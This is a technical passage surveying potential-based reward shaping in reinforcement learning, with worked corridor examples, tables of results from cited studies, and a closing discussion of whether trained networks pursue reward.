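The cancellation assumes that the agent measures time from the start of the episode. An agent that measures time from each new decision may change its plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership and weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefits give 30 on the step after that. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent is at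 the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every task.

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent makes a new plan at each step without foreseeing that it will replan later, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its mind, so it never buys the membership.

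Now let the potential be 12 after exercising and 0 everywhere else. The formula above adds 2/3 × 12 = 8 to the reward for exercising and subtracts 12 from the benefits. At the start, the plan is still worth −1 − 8/2 + 18/3 = 1, so the resolute agent behaves as before. But at the gym, exercising is now worth −8 + 18/2 = 1. The naïve agent therefore exercises, and the sophisticated agent, which foresees this, buys the membership.

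To leave these two agents' choices alone, the designer must lower the value that each assigns to every action by the potential of the current state. Working backwards from the end gives different rewards for each agent:

| Reward for | Original | Formula with d(t) | For the naïve agent | For the sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −8 | −10 | −10 |
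| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The naïve agent needs a different reward even for buying, a move between two states with zero potential, because at the start it weights the later rewards differently than it will at the gym. Skalse and Abate prove that suitable rewards exist for any potential if every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. But these rewards have no simple formula, and the designer needs to know the transition probabilities to compute them.

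## Potentials that depend on actions, on time or on the learner

Most of the potentials so far assign each state one number that stays fixed throughout training. This form often doesn't fit what designers know or want. They may know which action is good without being able to score states, or they may want to revise the potential as the agent learns. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places depends on everything the agent has already seen. The shaping terms can still cancel in all these cases, but this restricts how the agent chooses its actions or how the program tracks the potential.

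### Advice about actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their "look-ahead advice", which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, summarise, adds

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The potentials still cancel, except that of the first state and action, so the shaped value of taking a in s is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). This shift can differ between two actions in the same state, and then the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one.

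In the corridor, suppose the designer knows that going on to G is the right choice at B, and gives that choice a potential of 0.5 and everything else a potential of zero. Going on now has a shaped value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while going back and then finishing still has 0.81, so the shaping makes the right choice look worse.

The agent can correct for this by adding the potential back and choosing the action with the highest Q' + Φ. The two totals are then 1 and 0.81, as in the original task. With this correction, the agent recovers the optimal policy over the original states. The advice still helps at the start of training, when the agent's estimates of Q' are all zero and its choices follow Φ alone. Without the correction, the agent in the corridor can't settle on a policy, because turning back looks better (0.81 to 0.5) if it always goes on, and going on looks better (0.5 to 0) if it always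 turns back.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential may also change while the agent learns, for example because a network that estimates it improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the program reads each potential at the moment when the agent occupies the state. For a move from s at time t to s' at time t + 1, the shaping term is

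F = γΦ_(t+1)(s') − Φ_t(s),

or γΦ_new(s') − Φ_old(s) for short. This move adds γ^(t+1) Φ_(t+1)(s') to the return. The next move starts from s' at time t + 1 and subtracts exactly the same amount. Only −Φ_0(s₀) remains, provided that the potentials stay bounded and terminal states keep a potential of zero.

Some researchers had believed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its potential settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested agents with random potentials that never settled, and the guarantee held. The same argument covers several agents learning together, where shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged. It may still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes how they explore. (A changing potential also can't be replaced by a choice of initial value estimates, as a fixed one can.)

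The guarantee needs a larger state space than before, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes several cases. If the potential depends only on time, the state must include the time. If it depends on a running summary, such as how often the agent has visited each place, the state must include that summary, which must be enough to predict its own next value. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored data, the state would have to include those too, and Bahrpeyma argues that invariance over the original states then no longer follows.

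The potentials still cancel on every trajectory, so two complete episodes from the same start compare as they did without shaping, but a state no longer has a fixed shaped value. Suppose the agent learns the value of going on from B while Φ(B) is 0.5, and the value of going back while Φ(B) is 0.2. Its two estimates are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, so it prefers to go back. An agent that learns slowly averages over many such offsets. The averages are the same for each action if the potential changes independently of which action the agent is trying, so random potentials can be harmless in the long run.

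The agent's current estimate of each state's value is a natural choice for a changing potential, since the optimal values make the best potential. Bahrpeyma describes work by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), who used this estimate directly. They proved convergence for agents that store values in a table and reported faster training across a suite of Atari games. This method creates a feedback loop, because the estimate affects the rewards that the agent uses to update it. The proof does not cover this loop when the agent is a neural network.

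### Stale potentials and stored moves

New and old potentials are easy to pair incorrectly. Suppose Φ(A) and Φ(G) are zero, and the program uses a potential of 1 for B when the agent arrives but an outdated value of 0.5 when it leaves.

| | Both at 1 | Arrival at 1, departure at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping term, A to B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shaping term, B to A | −1 | −0.5 |
| One lap from A | 0 | 0.45 |
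| Laps forever | 0 | 2.37 |
| Straight to G, with task reward | 0.9 | 1.35 |

Each lap now earns 0.45, and the agent does better by never finishing.

A designer who fades out the shaping can make the same mistake by multiplying the whole shaping term by a weight that falls during training. If the weight is 1 on the move into B and 0.5 on the move out, the agent gets the full bonus for arriving but only half the penalty for leaving. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γw_(t+1)Φ(s') − w_tΦ(s), which applies each weight to the potential itself.

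Stored experience can also cause errors. Many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so a move's shaping reward may be based on a potential that has since changed. Suppose Φ(B) was 0.5 when the agent made its moves and is now 1. If the program updates only the potential of each move's next state, the shaping reward becomes 0.9 for the stored move from A to B but stays at −0.5 for the stored move from B to A, as shown in the right-hand column.

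The program can instead recompute both potentials in every stored move. The buffer then matches an ordinary task with one fixed potential, although that potential changes with each update. Alternatively, the program can keep the shaping rewards it first stored, which cancel along the trajectory on which the agent earned them. But a learner samples moves from many trajectories. If most of the sampled moves into B were stored after the potential changed, and most of the moves out of B were stored before, the profitable lap reappears. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which method works best.

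### Turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to save designers from having to find a potential. An expert may want to encourage the same action in two states without knowing whether it leads from one to the other. If it does, and the action has a potential of 1 in both states, the undiscounted shaping term for that move is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement to make it.

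Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, accepts any bonus R† that the expert cares to name. The agent learns a second table of action values, Φ, with −R† as its reward, and uses this table as a changing potential. Once the table has converged it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping term becomes the expert's bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the optimal policy would not change if Φ started at zero. On the 20 by 20 grid where an agent given the plain bonus had learned to cycle, their agent learned faster than one without advice.

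The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a shaping term that can turn into any bonus can turn into one that makes an agent shuttle back and forth forever. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the original proof. The proof sums the shaping terms from time 0, so shaping appears to lower each action value by Φ_0(s, a), which is zero by design. That holds only for the first state and action. From a later time t, the sum begins with −Φ_t(s, a), so the shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a). By then Φ_t is no longer zero and may differ between actions.

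In the corridor, for example, suppose the expert's bonus is 0.3 for stepping back from B to A, and the agent at first always goes on to G. The second table converges to −0.3 for stepping back and zero for everything else. Stepping back then has a shaped value of 0.81 + 0.3 = 1.11, which exceeds the 1 for going on, so the agent switches. Once it always steps back, the shaped value of doing so rises to 0.3/0.19 = 1.58, so it never switches again.

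Behboudian and colleagues' own counterexample is a 2 by 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. A "bad expert" gives a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. In fifty runs, agents using the method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and raising their initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help. Agents that added Φ_t to the shaped values before choosing an action found the optimal policy.

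However, this correction removed the benefit of good advice. With an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice at all. Positive advice lowers Φ during training, so the latest Φ is lower than the values used to shape earlier rewards. This makes the corrected action values too low, especially for the recommended action. For example, if Φ was −0.2 when the agent learned an action's shaped value and is −0.5 now, the corrected value is 0.3 too low.

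Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero in equal steps over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no influence, so the agent converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions for its learning algorithm. In the small grid, it reached the optimal policy with either expert. With good advice, it also learned faster than an agent without advice on the 20 by 20 grid and at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

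These results depend partly on tuning. On the small grid, the best settings removed bad advice after about 5 episodes and good advice after about 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't know in advance which setting to use, though a poor choice slows learning without changing the final policy.

### Paying back a bonus for novelty

When task rewards are very rare, designers often add a bonus for novelty or surprise, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. A simple version gives a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. Other versions reward the agent when a network fails to predict what the agent sees. Such bonuses can change the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things stayed in front of a screen that flashed random images.

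Their fix, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the earlier bonuses. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction for each bonus must grow with the delay. Suppose an episode has three moves, with γ = 0.9, and the first two earn bonuses of 1 and 0.5. The deduction on the third move is then 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and the deduction is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, so they cancel.

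At any point in an episode, the remaining shaping reward adds up to the negative of the bonuses already received, after adjusting for discounting, so the agent's next action can't change it. The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on later actions. The second condition excludes "empowerment", a bonus for states from which the agent's future actions have a large effect.

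Delaying the deduction also keeps the agent from learning too soon that the bonuses cancel out. But the agent receives the deduction in the state where the episode ends, which is often the goal, so it may learn to avoid states it should seek. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a centred version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction is zero on average.

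They tried both in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits in the current episode.

| Agent | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99: training steps | Moves per episode | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995: training steps | Moves per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred repayment | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
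| Plain repayment | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Bonus, no repayment | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not converge | 634.8 |

With the large bonus, centred repayment cut the training time to about a fifth and led to shorter routes. Plain repayment, which satisfies the same theorem, did no better than having no bonus. With the small bonus, the agent trained slightly faster when the bonus was left uncorrected. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier tasks the agent may learn to ignore the bonuses before it has solved the task.

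They also tested agents walking along a cliff edge to a goal. A prediction-error bonus kept the agent from reaching the goal, even when the plain method subtracted the bonus afterwards. With the centred method of subtraction, the agent matched the return of an agent with no bonus. On a longer cliff, in a 4-by-50 grid, it got a higher return than the agent with no bonus, but no agent learned a stable route.

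Bonuses can also be subtracted before the episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduces generalized reward matching, in which the designer chooses what fraction of each bonus to subtract at each later step. Subtracting the whole bonus immediately would cancel it. The fractions must add up to one by the end of the episode, and the program may subtract only bonuses it has already given.

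The paper proves that every scheme of this kind is equivalent to a potential difference. If the bonuses are treated as a loan, the potential is the agent's outstanding debt, which grows by a factor of 1/γ per step and is zero at the start and end of the episode. The potential depends on the history of bonuses as well as the current state, so the state space must include that history. According to Bahrpeyma, the method has passed tests in grid worlds with rare rewards, where uncorrected bonuses led agents to worse policies.

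Because of discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 a thousand steps later takes a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a method that lets the agent keep part of the bonus. The method uses two sets of learned values, one for the task reward and one for the bonuses, and reduces a bonus only when it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. It can also raise a bonus if the best action would otherwise rank below another.

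At B in the corridor, going on is worth 1 and going back is worth 0.81. If no other move earns a bonus, the method leaves a novelty bonus of 0.1 for going back unchanged, because the total of 0.91 is still below 1. It cuts a bonus of 0.5 to just under 0.19, because the full bonus would raise the total to 1.31.

The method works without a fixed end to the episode and without subtracting the bonus later, but it needs good value estimates. If the agent wrongly estimates that going back is the better action, the correction preserves that mistaken preference. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee assumes training eventually settles on stable policies. The method outperformed both the uncorrected bonus and the earlier repairs in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player scores the first points only after a long series of correct moves.

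*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), by Lidayan and colleagues, instead applies shaping to a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a task whose state includes what the agent has learned so far. The potential assigns a number to each history of experience, and the bonus is γ times the new potential, minus the old one. This bonus can reward the agent for learning something useful, since information has value in a BAMDP.

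Bahrpeyma reports two guarantees. In meta-learning, where researchers train a learning algorithm on many tasks, a bonus of this form is both necessary and sufficient to keep the best algorithm the same. The guarantee for a single task is weaker. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal. For example, the potential might be the fraction of a grid's squares that the agent has ever visited. Once the agent has visited nearly all of them, it has little left to gain by exploring. The upper limit also prevents a screen of random images from raising the potential indefinitely, even if the images keep surprising the agent.

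### A potential learned from pictures

A learned potential can also draw on knowledge from outside the task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. They gave it a short description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's experience, and had it choose the image in each pair that was closer to the goal. They then trained a second network to score images so that the chosen image tended to score higher than the other.

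The potential is this score, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9 and set to zero at terminal states. The limit of 0.9 keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive, since the task reward there is 1. As the agent explores, the program collects more judgements, retrains the scoring network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five runs of each method per task. Learning was faster than with the task reward alone in all seven, though only slightly faster for the drawer and the door. The gains were broadly larger where the model's judgements were more accurate. It was right 75% of the time for the microwave and 59% for the button, but only about 48% for the drawer and the door, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position in the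 pair. In the four tabletop tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second.

On the button task, the method outperformed a reward hand-designed by experts. An earlier method, which adds the learned score directly to the task reward, interfered with learning in three of the tasks, including the button task.

Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, to isolate the effect of accuracy, and ran twenty trials at each rate on the door task. Accuracy of 60% or more sped up learning. When every answer was wrong, the agents started more slowly but still learned to maximise the task reward. Shaping with a potential difference should allow this, but the evidence comes from only one task.

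Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to argue that the optimal policies stay the same even as the potential changes. In August 2026, Bahrpeyma declined to endorse this claim because of the replay buffer. The published description does not state whether the program recomputes both potentials in each stored move. If it updates only the potential of the state the move arrives at, the potentials no longer cancel. If it updates both, the agent faces a series of tasks with fixed potentials, which is not the situation the theorem describes.

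The second reading seems more natural, since the paper describes recomputing the whole shaping reward with the updated network. It is also much less damaging, because by the original theorem of 1999 every task in the series has the same optimal policies, even though the rewards change. It remains unproved that a network trained on these changing rewards will find an optimal policy.

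## What a learning algorithm does with a shaped reward

Even with a fixed potential, the 1999 theorem only compares the optimal policies of two tasks, and a training run may stop before the algorithm reaches an optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes such guarantees as fixed-point statements and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. For two simple kinds of algorithm, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of a potential on learning.

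### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each move it computes an error and adds a fixed fraction of it to the entry for that move:

error = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The first two terms together give a new estimate of the action's value from the reward r and the best entry for the next state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that make the same moves. The first gets the shaped reward and starts with a table of zeros. The second gets only the task reward, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). At the start, then, each entry of the second table exceeds the matching entry of the first by Φ(s). Suppose this is still true before some later move. If Q stands for the first learner's table, the second learner's error is

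r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]
= r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The second line is the first learner's error, so both learners change the entry by the same amount. The difference is therefore still Φ(s) after this move and, by induction, after every later one.

In the corridor with Φ(B) = 0.5, two learners that add half of each error to their tables go through these steps:

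| Move | Error, both learners | New entry, shaped reward | New entry, table started at Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| B to A | −0.298 | −0.149 | 0.351 |
| A to B | 0.225 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| B to G | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The entries for A agree because Φ(A) = 0, and those for B always differ by 0.5.

The two learners make the same moves only if they also choose actions in the same way. Wiewiora requires the probability of each action to depend only on the differences between the entries for a state. Always picking the action with the highest entry meets this condition, as does picking it most of the time and a random action otherwise. Choosing actions with probability proportional to their entries does not. Such an agent at B would go on to G 55% of the time with the optimal values, 1 and 0.81, but 62% of the time with the shaped values, 0.5 and 0.31.

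A designer whose agent stores its values in a table can therefore initialise the table with the potential instead of adding shaping rewards. The equivalence also means that a potential affects learning speed in the same way as initial values do. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, while high initial values guarantee that it finds one in polynomial time in deterministic environments. When states are continuous, there is no table to initialise, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may then have an added benefit, because a potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's estimates can't represent.

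### Adding a constant to the potential

If a potential acts through the starting values, its overall level should matter as well as its shape. Müller and Kudenko worked out how it matters when every entry starts at q. The first time the agent tries an action that doesn't end the episode, the entry rises if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q and falls if it is smaller. With γ = 0.95 and q = 1, the shaped reward must exceed 0.05 for the entry to rise.

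Even the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, can fail this test. Its shaped reward is zero for the best action, so if the estimates start at q = 1, every action at first returns less than its estimate and the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they start at q = −1, the estimates for some poor actions rise and the agent may keep repeating those actions. On a 25 by 25 grid, agents with either starting value had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked, and starting 0.01 away from zero gave steadier results.

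Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to change the potential and leave the table as it is. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for every move except the one that ends the episode. If ordinary moves earn a task reward of r, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)q − r, which makes a move with no shaping reward neutral. They tested this with Q-learning on a grid, and with a deep Q-network (a neural network in place of the table) on two standard control problems.

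| Task | Reward for an ordinary step | Shifts b that worked | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward only at the goal | 0 | −0.05, 0 or 0.05, for tables starting at −1, 0 or 1 | No improvement in 250,000 steps with the wrong shift |
| Grid, cost per step | −1 | 0.95, 1 or 1.05, for the same tables | Even with the right shift, some runs never converged |
| Cart Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | +1 | Zero or below | Scores near zero with any positive shift |
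| Mountain Car (rock a car out of a valley) | −1 | 0 and 1, with 1 the better | No other shift solved the task reliably |

All the potentials in a row differ only by a constant, which cancels out of every comparison between complete episodes, yet some led to a good policy and others didn't. The move that ends the episode probably explains much of this difference. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 100 to the reward for that move. In Cart Pole an episode ends early when the pole falls, so a positive shift rewards the agent for dropping it. The agent loses more than that in later rewards, but a network whose estimates start near zero hasn't learned this yet. In Mountain Car the episode ends at the top of the hill, so the same extra reward encourages the agent to reach its goal. On the grid with a cost per step, Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when time ran out, so the agent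 received about 20 extra wherever it was. In some runs the agent then kept moving back and forth into the square where it had received this reward.

### The potential as a baseline

A policy-gradient method needs no table. It adjusts the weights of a policy network directly, making each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. If G_t is the return from step t onwards, the average update is

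E[Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · G_t],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and ∇log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of action a in state s.

Shaping turns G_t into G_t − Φ(s_t), by the cancelling sum. For any one state s, the average of the extra part over the available actions is

−Φ(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇1 = 0.

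The first step holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average update is therefore the same under every potential. Statisticians call a quantity subtracted this way a baseline, and use it to reduce noise.

The agent that tosses a coin at B shows how much the noise can vary. Suppose its policy has a single weight, the log-odds of going on to G. At even odds, going on adds 0.5 times the return to this weight, and going back subtracts 0.5 times the return. The return averages 1 after going on and 0.68 after going back.

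| Φ(B) | Update after going on | Average update after going back | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −100 | 50.50 | −50.34 | 0.08 |

With Φ(B) = 0.84, the value of B under this policy, either choice produces an update in the right direction. With Φ(B) = −100, which still leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, the useful signal of 0.08 is tiny compared with the swings of 50. Even ignoring the randomness in the return after going back, the noise in the average would take about 400,000 visits to B to shrink to the size of the signal, compared with 28 visits without shaping.

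### Critics that learn from their own estimates

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't wait for full returns. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state, and judge a move by its one-step error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

If an agent's critic gives V, adding a shaping term to r produces the same error that an unshaped agent would compute with a critic that gives V + Φ. The potential therefore acts as a correction to the critic's output. If the critic gives zero everywhere at the start, the move from A to B has an error of 0 without shaping and 0.45 with Φ(B) = 0.5, so the agent gets a positive signal before it has seen the goal. Once the critic has learned the unshaped values minus Φ, the errors are the same as those of a trained unshaped agent, and the potential has no further effect.

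*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* lists what this identity requires in practice: zero potential at terminal states, correct bootstrapping at time limits, and unnormalised rewards. The critic must also be able to learn V − Φ. A table can store any value for each state, but changing a network's output for one state also changes its output for others. If the designer computed Φ from a full map, an agent with a limited view may not observe enough to infer it.

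An imperfect critic does more damage here than an imperfect baseline. With full returns, a bad baseline only adds noise, which averages out. With one-step errors, a wrong V(s') changes the average update itself, so more samples won't help. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise between the two, which adds up later errors with diminishing weights:

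δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the sum includes only the first error, and at 1 it equals the full return minus V(s_t).

Schulman and colleagues point out that this is a form of reward shaping. Each error δ is a shaped reward with the critic as the potential, and the estimate is the return of the shaped task under the steeper discount γλ. When λ is below 1, this discount doesn't match the γ in the shaping term, so the potentials don't fully cancel. The state reached k steps later still contributes (1 − λ)γ(γλ)^(k−1) times its estimated value. If the critic is right, these contributions make up on average for the future reward that the steeper discount removes, but if it is wrong, they bias the estimate.

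Suppose the critic values B correctly at 1 but A at 1.5 instead of 0.9, and the agent moves from B back to A, returns to B and then finishes. The three errors are 0.35, −0.6 and 0. At λ = 0 the estimate for going back is 0.35, higher than the 0 for finishing, so the update favours the wrong action. At λ = 0.95 the estimate is −0.16, close to the true −0.19. It has the wrong sign whenever λ is below about 0.65.

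### Clipping and running normalisation

Programs often alter rewards before the learner sees them. Bahrpeyma names reward normalisation as one case where guarantees need extra conditions. Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, is the clearest example of the problem because it can change the optimal behaviour.

With Φ(B) = 0.5, the corridor's shaping terms are 0.45 for entering B and −0.5 for leaving it. Clipping at ±0.4 changes them to 0.4 and −0.4. A lap from A then earns 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04 instead of 0, so looping forever is worth 0.04/0.19 = 0.21. Finishing is worth 0.94, so the agent still finishes. But with Φ(B) = 5 and clipping at ±4, looping is worth 2.1 and finishing is worth 1.3. The clipped terms equal the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) with a potential of 4 at B, and the hidden reward in that difference makes looping the better choice.

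Clipping the whole reward is worse. With Φ(B) = 5 and a limit of ±1, entering B earns 1. The rewards for leaving B, −4 for entering the goal and −5 for going back, are both clipped to −1. Entering the goal then earns no more than going back, and the agent does better to loop.

Running normalisation divides each reward by an estimate of how widely rewards or returns have varied so far. If the divisor stayed fixed, this would be harmless positive scaling. But if it grows by 1% between the move into B and the move out, a lap earns 0.45 − 0.45/1.01, or about 0.004. That error fades as the estimate settles. A large potential has a more lasting effect, since it raises the divisor and so shrinks the task reward. If the divisor reached 48, the gap of 0.19 between the two actions at B would become 0.004, which matters if the algorithm also pays a bonus of fixed size for keeping its choices random.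 A normaliser that subtracted the average reward as well would add a constant to every step, which can change when an agent prefers to end the episode. (Some methods for training language models normalise over a group of answers instead.)

### What happened in trained networks

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated running robot with ten leg joints. Their baseline reward had terms for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, plus penalties for jerky movements and strain on the joints. They compared it with two versions that also had terms for staying upright, keeping the body 0.6 metres off the ground and holding the legs straight. One version added these terms directly, and the other added them as potentials. They trained ten agents on each of the three rewards with proximal policy optimization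 (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made it more reliable. The variance in return between runs was 0.95 with potentials, compared with 1.91 with the direct terms and 2.03 with no shaping. Changing a term's weight from a tenth to ten times its usual value also made much less difference when the term was a potential. A direct term with a large weight led the robot to hold its torso upright instead of running well.

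The guarantee did not strictly apply, however, because Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping terms and 0.99 for the agent. They did this because training was unstable with the correct term. Müller and Kudenko's analysis suggests a reason for the instability. When potentials are positive, a move that improves the state still earns a negative shaping reward unless the potential rises by at least (1 − γ)/γ of its current value. This robot chose actions a hundred times a second, so the potential had to rise by about 1% every hundredth of a second. Using γ = 1 in the shaping terms avoids the penalty but adds a reward of 0.01Φ(s') on each step, so the agents also received each term as a direct reward, at about a hundredth of the potential's size.

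*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* used the exact form with PPO in 160 runs. The authors fixed the conditions and main tests in advance, except for one later experiment. An agent that saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 patch of a 9 by 9 grid had to find the single gap in a line of wall or lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest safe path. Each score below is an average success rate over training, from ten runs.

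| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the gap that the shortest path goes through. A potential based on straight-line distance often directs agents into the lava. With that potential, agents died in more than half of the episodes during the first 500,000 steps, compared with about a fifth without shaping. Agents given a bonus for progress but no penalty for retreat failed in all 20 runs.

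The 0.65 in the last row combines seven runs that learned the task well with three that went round in loops and never learned it. In those three runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. This doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, because two of ten new runs still failed after the researchers raised the potential by 1, which made waiting reduce the total reward. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that reward normalisation may be to blame, but they tested neither explanation.

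A better potential does not always help. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to play a broker in a trading game whose equations they could solve, so they could use the exact optimal value, V∗, as the potential. This gave no reliable improvement. The policy network could learn the optimal actions well when shown them directly, but the critics did not reliably rank similar actions. One possible reason is that V∗ depends on random customer orders in this game, so a single shaped reward may be too noisy to give much information about the action, even though its average is exactly right.

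Other results are mixed. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped on Atari games. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports that the same approach made learning worse in some other environments. In *MAPL* (2026), a study of walking robots, converting the learned rewards from two earlier methods to potential-difference form often made training unstable or caused it to level off early.

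Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, conclude that invariance is the wrong aim. They report that methods guaranteeing it often do worse than training on the designer's hand-made reward alone. Their method trains one policy on the hand-made reward and a second on its sum with the task reward, and puts more weight on the task reward whenever the second policy does worse than the first at the task. This suits a designer who trusts the hand-made reward and mostly wants a better policy than it gives. Invariance is still useful to a designer who doesn't trust the hand-made reward and wants to know that it can't make the wrong behaviour optimal.

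### Whether trained networks pursue reward

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, raise the more basic objection that the theorem is about policies that maximise reward, and a trained network does not necessarily aim to maximise it. In policy-gradient training, reward determines how the weights change after an action, and the network may never receive it as an input. An agent trained in the corridor might learn to head for G or to keep moving right, since both earn the same reward there. Proofs that Q-learning finds an optimal policy don't answer this objection, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is impossible in a large environment.

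Critics of this view argue that training still favours whatever earns more reward. A network that understands its situation well enough may earn more by choosing actions for their reward than by pursuing any substitute goal, and training would then tend to produce such a network. Others note that the objection is weaker for agents that plan ahead with a learned model of their rewards.

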